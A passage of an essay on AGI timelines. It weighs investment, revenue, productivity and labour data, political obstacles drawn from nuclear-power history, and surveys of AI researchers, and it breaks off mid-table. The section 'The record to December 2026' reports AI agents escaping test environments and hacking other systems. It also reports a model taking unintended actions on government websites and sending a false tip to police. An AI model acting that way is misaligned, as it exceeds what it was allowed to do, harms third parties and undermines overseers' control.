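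The lab rates two of the 12 series it tracks as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and it sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The ratings slightly overstate the case. For each series, the lab simulates what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010, and counts the latest values as strong evidence if they are higher than 95% of the simulations. A series that has risen steadily since the 1990s can therefore be rated strong even if AI has had no effect on it. Both series rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in fixed assets, are continuing old upward trends. Growth in output and productivity, which should change most in a transformation, looks ordinary.

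### What capital spending implies

Investment is the most dramatic of these series. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023 and $381 billion in 2025. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the five companies' plans for 2026 at $755 billion. That is about 2.4% of American GDP, although some of the money goes abroad, compared with a peak of around 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. The plans have grown since. Figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) add up to as much as $740 billion, compared with $690 billion in Wachter and Wachter's table.

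Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even. They assume that servers last four years, so a company that isn't expanding replaces a quarter of its equipment each year. In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion. If all of that went to replacing old equipment, they owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 through 2027 they will spend about $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027, for which no company has issued formal guidance.

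In the model, a company whose equipment becomes m times as productive wants m times as much of it. The cost over four years, in billions of dollars, is then

620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m] = 2,452

The 0.25 is spending to replace worn-out equipment in the first year, m − 1 is spending on expansion, and 0.75m is spending on replacements in the larger stock over the next three years. Solving for m gives about 2.7. If productivity in the AI sector has risen by less than that, the companies are losing money. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth*, Jessica Wachter describes the companies as catching up with a productivity boom that has essentially already happened.

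A 2.7-fold jump adds only about 5% to American output by 2030, because the AI sector starts at about 3% of the economy. That is still much more than the productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated by studying AI's effects task by task. Wachter and Wachter also allow for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
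|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The investment data support only the top row. Wachter and Wachter gave each year a 50% chance of a jump because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty, not because they inferred it from anyone's spending. They call the bottom row the singularity scenario, but 58% over seven years is about 7% a year, well short of transformative AI.

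Even the 2.7 reflects what managers believe, and they can be wrong. Telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s than their customers needed. Companies may also overbuild because each hopes to win a market that only one or two of them can have. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company separately, which gives jumps ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This doesn't really answer the objection, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers will build more data centers even if its technology hasn't improved.

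AI executives predict far more than this spending implies. Elon Musk expects the economy to double in five or six years. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, would take about three further jumps, one more than their most extreme scenario includes. The five large companies could justify their data centers by expecting AI to be very profitable, even if it never becomes AGI.

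### Revenue and output

Revenue is better evidence of what AI can do now, because customers can stop paying if a model disappoints them. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue had reached $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI developers already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

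That is extraordinary growth for two companies, but $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US GDP. Revenue can also understate how much work AI does. If competition pushes the price of AI work far below human wages, AI could do a tenth of all office work while generating revenue worth much less than a tenth of office salaries. A forecaster who waited for revenue to reach trillions of dollars might therefore recognize AGI late.

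The AI boom's effect on total output is small so far. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centers has raised American GDP by about 0.3%. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one that had no data-center boom. Most of the money buys imported equipment, which adds to the output of the countries that make it. Rising share prices have also made households richer and more willing to spend, which brings the estimated total effect to about 0.6%. Furman adds that the extra demand came when the economy was already near full employment, so the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates to contain it. Higher rates discourage other investment, such as housing.

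Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) shows the same offset in the national accounts, where imports of computers and chips cancel much of what investment in them contributes. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026), the economist Torsten Slok credits AI investment with more than twice Furman's combined figure. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since Slok estimates a contribution to recent growth and Furman a change in the level of GDP. Any estimate that doesn't subtract imports will also be much higher. Furman's estimate may also be too low. He warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because it was estimated from calm periods.

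These estimates measure the demand created by building data centers and by rising share prices, not what AI can do. Building data centers that never worked would add to GDP in the same way while the boom lasted. Econbrowser cites a French central bank study that attributes about half of America's 2% consumption growth in 2025 to gains in share prices. Those gains depended on hopes for AI, and some were lost when share prices fell in the autumn of 2026.

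### Productivity and jobs

If AI is doing useful work, output per hour should rise, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks it has begun to. He estimates that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). The government had just cut its count of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace, so output per worker was evidently higher than previously thought.

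*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, suggests that recent productivity figures look more like those after the 2009 financial crisis than those of the 1995 to 2000 computer boom. After the crisis, productivity rose because employers cut hours faster than output fell. During the computer boom, output growth itself rose to about 5% a year from a norm of 3%. This comparison can't rule out AI, though, because an economy that was replacing workers with software would also show steady output and weak hiring.

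Data on how much people use AI are more informative. According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist, generative AI was involved in 5.7% of American working hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If the share rose by three percentage points over all of 2025, workers would have had to get more than 40% more done in each additional hour of AI-assisted work to account for the extra 1.3 points of productivity growth. That is possible for some programming but unlikely for the writing help and information searches that made up much of the use. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that the pickup in productivity probably comes from causes that predate generative AI. Furman sees some signs of a contribution from AI in 2026 but calls them "debatable and not large". Workplace use has surely grown since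 mid-2025, so the 2026 productivity figures will be a better test than those for 2025.

Employment data are similarly hard to interpret. American payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, but unemployment was only 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) compares this with the 319,000 construction jobs that data centers have added above the previous trend. The layoff count could overstate AI's effect, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or understate it, because they may reduce hiring without laying anyone off.

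Call centers should be among the first employers to shrink, because chatbots can often handle their conversations. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs finds that employment worldwide has fallen 5.3% since its peak in December 2023. The decline ended more than ten years of growth, but it is small for nearly three years in an occupation so exposed to AI. If general automation follows the same course, statistics for the whole labor market will show AGI well after it exists.

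### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is meant to measure automation before it reaches the labor market. To create it, Mazeika and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) collected projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, gave the same projects to AI agents, and had people judge whether a client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. An agent gets no credit for doing most of a project. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%. Its predecessor Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

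No official statistic changed nearly as much in that year, so a forecaster who relied only on productivity data would have missed almost all of this progress. The index moves early because it leaves out the things that slow adoption, such as the need to trust the agent, change contracts or reorganize departments. It is also closer to the definition of AGI than most benchmarks are, because each task is work that someone once paid for.

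An agent that scores 41.3% can't necessarily take over 41.3% of freelance work, because clients can't tell in advance which projects it will get right. Someone still has to check them all, and for some projects checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. A rise from 40% to 95% could therefore affect employment much more than a rise from 2.5% to 40%. The index also covers only work that a person can do alone and deliver as a file, which excludes nursing, plumbing and managing a team.

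### Why the gains could come late

Factory electrification is the usual example used to explain why a powerful technology can coincide with weak productivity figures. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) described how older factories had one large engine that drove all the machinery through belts. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order the work required. The need to redesign factories in this way is a large part of why the gains took decades.

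Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added a reason why measured productivity may fall before it rises. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a day, and their company takes ten of them off production to redesign its processes around AI. Output falls to 90 with the same payroll, so measured productivity drops 10%. The redesign is valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count it as output. When it is finished, all 100 workers go back to production and make 120 units a day. Measured productivity then rises by a third, from 90 to 120, although the true improvement is 20%. They named this pattern the productivity J-curve because the dip and the rise look like a J on a graph. In Fortune's report, Brynjolfsson describes 2025 as the start of a "harvest phase", when the earlier investment begins to pay off.

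The J-curve is plausible, but it is not much use for forecasting on its own because it fits both low and high productivity growth. Low growth can be attributed to the investment phase and high growth to the later phase of returns, and the theory has no set length for either. It can be tested on individual companies. Those that spent heavily on reorganization should fall behind similar companies at first and then overtake them, while companies that only bought AI subscriptions should see little change.

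People who expect a short lag reply that AI should spread faster than electric motors did, because it arrives over the internet, works on computers that companies already own, and improves without the customer replacing anything. An AI that works like a remote employee, reading the company's messages and asking questions when instructions are unclear, would require far less redesign than a tool that only performs isolated tasks. And if established companies adapt too slowly, new ones built around AI can take their customers, since they have no old systems to replace.

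So far, access has spread much faster than intensive use. The Nightly reports that only about 13% of working-age American adults used generative AI every day, and that overall usage rose from about 30% to 36% during 2025. Adoption has been faster than it was for electric motors, but it has grown much more slowly than the models have improved. However, most of these figures describe chatbots, while the strongest argument for a short lag concerns agents that can complete whole projects, which hardly existed in 2025.

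In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They call the technology transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which make up much of what organizations do. A hospital or a court also has to decide who is responsible when an AI makes a mistake, and improving the model doesn't settle that question.

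Their argument is convincing for most of the economy, and it implies that flat productivity figures are poor evidence against early AGI. If institutions delay the effects by 10 or 20 years, productivity in 2026 would look the same whether AGI was coming in 2028 or 2045. The argument is less convincing for AI companies, which have few old procedures to protect and a strong incentive to use their own models. These companies are also too small to affect national statistics. The AI sector is about 3% of output, so even a 50% rise in its production in one year would add only 1.5 percentage points to GDP growth, and AI research is a small part of that sector. An AI company could therefore automate most of its research, and possibly build AGI, before economists could detect the change in any official series.

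## The case from politics: regulation, public opposition, war and rivalry

Governments could stop AGI development even if chips kept getting cheaper and investors kept paying for them. They could ban it, regulate it heavily, or fight a war that cuts off the supply of chips. They could also speed it up if each fears that a rival will build AGI first. These possibilities are harder to measure than compute or productivity, so forecasters tend to leave them out or guess.

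Trevor Klee, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur, argued in 2022 that leaving out politics makes AGI timelines far too early. He was writing for a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20% and offered $1.5 million to anyone who could persuade it to go below 3%. Klee pointed out that the fund's reasons were all technical. He compared its attitude to that of an executive at the reactor maker Westinghouse, who complained in March 1979 that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, was unfair to the industry. The accident at Three Mile Island happened ten days later, and by September 200,000 people were protesting against nuclear power in New York.

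### Klee's accidents and the 2% estimate

The mishap that Klee predicts would come from AI that has begun to take over planning and management. He gives several examples:

- A populist politician uses an AI that fills websites with propaganda and creates fake accounts to promote them. Congress then makes suppliers of large datasets check who their customers are.
- An AI security system keeps a school locked during a shooting, and students can't get out. New rules require a human override in all AI.
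- An AI video personality convinces viewers that pedophiles run a school, and a riot kills several people. Developers become legally liable for what their models say.
- A drug cartel uses AI to invent new forms of methamphetamine, and the Drug Enforcement Administration claims authority over all AI models.
- A military drone makes a terrible mistake, or terrorists release one in the United States. AI becomes a military technology that civilians can't freely develop.

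Klee expects these to add cost, paperwork and legal risk to AI development, but not to end it. In the worst case, a new model would become as hard to develop as a new drug or a nuclear plant. The drug comparison suggests a much shorter delay than the nuclear one, because drug companies still bring out new products every year. Rules like theirs would more plausibly delay AGI by years than by decades.

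Klee doubts that Western restrictions would let China take the lead, because China would probably restrict AI too. Its leaders have sacrificed economic growth for control before, as in their crackdown on technology companies and their COVID lockdowns. If Western officials warned that AGI could become a rival to the state, Chinese officials would take notice. This argument is plausible for AI that a government can't control, but less so for AI that strengthens the police or the army, which Chinese officials would have good reason to want.

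A reader worked out in the comments what the 2% estimate requires, and Klee agreed. He must be about 95% sure that a serious incident will happen before AGI, and about 95% sure that it would then push AGI past 2043:

20% × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 2%

If both figures were 70%, the result would be about 10%. The estimate therefore depends on near certainty about two things, and the main evidence for the second is the history of nuclear power.

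### What was already happening to nuclear power

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before the Three Mile Island accident. *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a report from the US Energy Information Administration, gives the yearly figures.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors canceled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
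| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

Utilities canceled 100 reactors in these years, 52 of them before 1979. More cancellations followed, and Hultman and Koomey (2013) estimate that 40% of all cancellations from 1960 to 2010 came before the accident.

The main cause was slower growth in electricity demand. A reactor took at least five years to build, so utilities had to order it based on a forecast. Demand had grown about 7% a year since 1960, and utilities planned to nearly double their capacity in ten years. After the 1973 oil embargo raised energy prices and caused a recession, growth fell to around 3% a year, which requires only 34% more capacity over the same period. By September 1974, utilities had postponed 70 reactors already on order, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction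 Delay and Cost 6*. Utilities normally kept 15–20% more capacity than peak demand required, but Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, calculate that the surplus reached 35% in 1975.

Reactors were also becoming harder to finance. Utilities had to borrow for years before a plant earned anything, and interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. Builders had started some reactors with as little as 10% of the design finished, which made expensive changes likely. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, although none had a comparable accident.

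Utilities gave similar reasons. They cited lower demand forecasts for 52 of the 100 canceled reactors, financial limits for 44 and regulation for 38, often naming more than one. EIA doubts that regulation alone justified canceling a plant, though it could make nuclear power more expensive than coal. Fear of a meltdown can't explain why utilities also canceled 39 fossil-fuel plants. GAO, Congress's auditor, also lists slower demand growth first among the causes in *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980).

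The accident did make things worse. Regulators issued no operating licenses for ten months and required evacuation plans for every new plant. GAO later found that the accident hardened public opposition and brought closer scrutiny of the industry. Researchers still disagree about how much the accident mattered. Koomey and Hultman judge that the other causes together did more to prevent new orders, while Poberejsky and Gex argue in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (2024) that the accident halted the growth of the reactor fleet and held back nuclear research.

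Demand and interest rates explain why reactor orders collapsed in the 1970s better than they explain why construction permits didn't resume for three decades. Koomey and Hultman attribute part of the gap to a 1978 law that opened electricity generation to competition, which left investors to bear the cost of overruns that utilities had previously passed on to customers. Public distrust and stricter rules probably contributed, but nobody has separated their effects. Klee's example therefore suggests that an accident can help keep a struggling industry from recovering, but it is much weaker evidence that an accident can stop a booming one. Klee needs to show the latter because AI companies are still expanding rapidly.

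AI is also harder to stop than nuclear power in some ways. A new safety rule could force a utility to rebuild a half-finished reactor, while an AI company that releases several models a year can often comply in its next model. Developers in several countries compete, and anyone can copy a model whose weights are public. But only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and their data centers are about as easy to find as reactors, so a determined government could stop work on the most advanced models.

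Military interest may protect AI as well as restrict it. The US Navy kept building nuclear submarines after the Three Mile Island accident. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute that began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. An appeals court let the designation stand, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Klee expected military involvement to slow AI down, but in this case the military asked for fewer limits.

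### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten probabilities

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) treats politics as one group of obstacles among several. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. Their target is much more demanding than AGI as most forecasters define it. AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and must already be in use on a large scale. They list ten conditions for this and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have been met.

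| Condition to be met by 2043 | Kind | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | Technical | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | Technical | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | Technical | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | Technical | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | Technical | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | Derailment | 70% |
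| Early AGIs don't cause or advise a delay | Derailment | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | Derailment | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | Derailment | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | Derailment | 95% |

The chance of avoiding every derailment is

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.38

and the chance of completing every technical step is

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 ≈ 0.011

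Multiplying the 1.1% chance that every technical step succeeds by the 38% chance that nothing derails progress gives a forecast of 0.4%. The technical steps lower the forecast much more than the possible derailments do. On a logarithmic scale, the derailments account for about 18% of the reduction from certainty to 0.4%.

The derailments could matter even to a technical optimist, because they cut any technical forecast by the same 62%. Someone 90% confident in the technology would end up at 34%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may also be too pessimistic about the technology. Their lowest probability, for the cost of running AGI, relies partly on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. That is at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, which Cotra used.

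Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that their 70% figure for regulation is a guess. They worked out the figure for war in more detail. A group of superforecasters had given a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years, which implies 1 − 0.86³, or about 36%, over 15 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also considered other forecasts and the chance that progress toward AGI would itself provoke an attack. They settled on a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline. The chance of derailment by war is then 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%.

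### Are the ten factors independent?

Multiplying the probabilities doesn't require the conditions to be independent, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they were careful about this, and they raised the risks of regulation and war because both become more likely as AGI approaches. But it is hard to imagine a world that has met nine conditions and then judge the tenth. For instance, a world that has avoided a war over Taiwan and a terrible pandemic is also less likely to have had a depression, so the probability of avoiding a depression should perhaps be higher than 95%.

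If the five derailment figures are unconditional probabilities, the chance of avoiding all the disasters depends on how much they overlap. It would be 70%, the lowest single figure, if they overlapped as much as possible, and 15% if they never overlapped. The final forecast would then lie between about 0.2% and 0.7%, so connections among the disasters don't change the conclusion.

Connections among the technical steps matter far more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who think some factors rise and fall together to keep only the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Doing this for all five technical steps leaves 16%, which raises the forecast to 0.16 × 0.38, or 6%, 15 times the original. Linking all five steps this closely is an extreme assumption, but AI that was good at research could help design robots, chips and better training methods. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that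 factories and power plants take years to build, however good the designer is.

The risk of derailment also depends on when AGI would arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that if AGI came by 2043, it would probably come near the end of that period, leaving nearly 20 years in which a derailment could happen. They tell readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the derailment risks substantially. If the 62% risk is spread evenly over 20 years, it is about 5% a year, and the chance of avoiding derailment for five years is 78%. The risk probably isn't even, since they argue that regulation and war become more likely as AGI approaches.

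### Rivalry as an accelerator

Competition between states could instead bring AGI forward. The United States built an atomic bomb in about three years because it feared that Germany would build one, and it put people on the moon eight years after President Kennedy set that goal during the race with the Soviet Union. A government that sees AGI the same way could pay for data centers, waive environmental rules and refuse any pause that its rival might not observe. Such rivalry would lower the risk of regulation in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list but raise the risk of war, so the two risks shouldn't simply be added together.

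Rivalry also leads countries to obstruct each other. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the rules several times. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work. The controls probably explain part of this gap, though Huawei would have some production problems even without them.

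The controls are also incomplete. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). China is developing substitutes too. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek already runs much of the traffic for one of its models on Huawei's newest chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). The best Chinese models are only months behind American ones, a much smaller gap than the one in hardware.

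Slowing China has little effect on when the first AGI arrives as long as an American company is ahead, but it would matter a great deal if the United States stopped. A Chinese site with 7% of Colossus 2's compute would have to grow 14-fold to match it. That would take about 2.9 years if the site grew 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide AI chip sales have recently. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, China could match the present effective compute of Colossus 2 in about 16 months. These are rough figures for single sites, and export controls could keep China's growth below the world rate. But they suggest that an American halt would delay AGI for decades only if China halted too, so Klee's forecast depends on his claim about China.

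Rivalry over Taiwan could cause the longest delay. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips. Its chairman had warned that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate, because they depend on constant supplies of materials, parts and software from Europe, Japan and the United States. Even a bloodless takeover followed by sanctions could therefore stop production. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's own plants abroad could replace some of the output, but moving a chip design to another factory takes years.

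An invasion would stop the growth that compute forecasts assume, though companies could keep using the chips they already own. It would delay AGI if those chips weren't enough to build it. A war in 2032 would come too late to matter if Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, but it could delay AGI by many years if AGI needs another thousandfold increase in compute.

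Rivalry probably speeds up AI development in the leading country in peacetime, mainly by making its government reluctant to intervene. The evidence is thin, because private companies pay for most of the work and would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry.

### The record to December 2026

AI has already caused several incidents of the kind Klee had in mind, though none on the scale of Three Mile Island. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. One model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. Anthropic suspended live internet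 access for all its internal evaluations, which presumably slowed some of its testing, but nobody has published an estimate of the delay.

Lawsuits have not measurably slowed development either. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, after Florida had sued the company in June (Tech Policy Press, October 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). If the states win, OpenAI might have to change its product but not limit its research. A more ambitious suit by Public Citizen and other nonprofits asks a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, November 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*).

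Congress has not passed a ban, but in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reports that Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The narrower ban could still delay AGI considerably, because the earliest AGI timelines depend on AI taking over AI research.

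The European Union already has stronger powers. Since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to Reuters. These powers have not yet visibly slowed any model. A sales ban in Europe would reduce a company's revenue but would not stop it from training models in the United States.

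Opposition to data centers has gone furthest. Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counts the towns, cities and counties with a ban or moratorium. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found that in most states at least one community had moved to pause construction. New York imposed a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale centers in July. Zafar (2026), in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*, reports that 14 states had considered such a moratorium and that Maine's proposal failed by one vote. The $130 billion in the title is the value of projects that stalled in one quarter.

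Texas imposed such a pause in August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centers from connecting to the grid. In late 2025 he had wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development". In September he also halted environmental permits for data centers (Cobler 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The state planned to audit up to 300 projects, most of them data centers (Cobler 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*), and the grid operator hoped to finish by December (Walton 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). Permitting continued despite the pause, with 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the governor's order (Baddour 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). Regulators resumed reviewing permits in mid-November, about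 eight weeks after Abbott had halted them and shortly after the election in which he was running (Scripps News 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

The research firm SemiAnalysis went through planned projects one by one to see how much local moratoriums delay construction, as Tom's Hardware reports in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). Areas with moratoriums contain about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity, but only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, are likely to be late. Most moratoriums don't cover the relevant site or permit, or expire too soon to matter. Companies expect to open 38 gigawatts in 2027, so the delayed capacity equals about three weeks of construction at that pace. This small delay is the only measured slowdown from any of these political pressures.

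The audit leaves out the Texas permit pause, and it can't count projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. The second omission may become more important, because Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) finds that governments increasingly adopt restrictions before any developer has applied. Politics can also combine with physical shortages. SemiAnalysis attributes the delay of one Oracle site until 2029 to the lack of a gas pipeline and the regulation that followed from it.

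Klee was right that the public might turn against AI before AGI arrived, but the strongest opposition so far arose without an accident. Abbott's order concerned electricity, water and who pays for them, and a developer can address those complaints by building its own power plant or moving to another state. Fear of AI itself would be harder to address and could lead to national limits on training. Klee's forecast runs to 2043, so the absence of such limits in 2026 doesn't refute it. But if AGI is only a few years away, legislators would have to act much faster than they have so far to impose limits before it arrives.

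## The case from beliefs: surveys, crowd forecasts and expectations

Surveys and crowd forecasts record when people expect AGI, whatever their evidence. A forecaster can pool the answers in the hope that individual errors cancel out, but the result is only as good as the respondents' knowledge. A widespread belief can also change when AGI arrives, even if it is mistaken, because investors who think AGI is near fund data centers and programmers who think so go to work for AI companies.

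### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about timelines since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. The researchers contacted people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities for a milestone, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is usually the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

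| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the source of the 2016 figure, put full automation 122 years away. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months before the 2023 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in late 2019, also found little sign that timelines were shortening before ChatGPT. Its respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, although the change was not statistically significant.

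A low response rate would be a problem if people who expect AGI soon were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives some reasons to doubt that this effect was large. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. But people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

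The bigger weakness is that the respondents answered in 2023, before the first reasoning models. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but still listed the results as forthcoming in October 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

### The 69-year gap

The survey's two milestones are nearly the same event. HLMI covers every task, and full automation covers every occupation. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, machines that reached the first milestone should have reached the second or be close to it. Yet the dates forecast in 2023 are 69 years apart. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions and not from differences between respondents.

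Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they mention several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or ignored the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

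Asking for probabilities instead of years also had a large effect, though the change looks even more trivial. Half the respondents named the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw median answers.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance at the longest date offered |
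|---|---|---|---|
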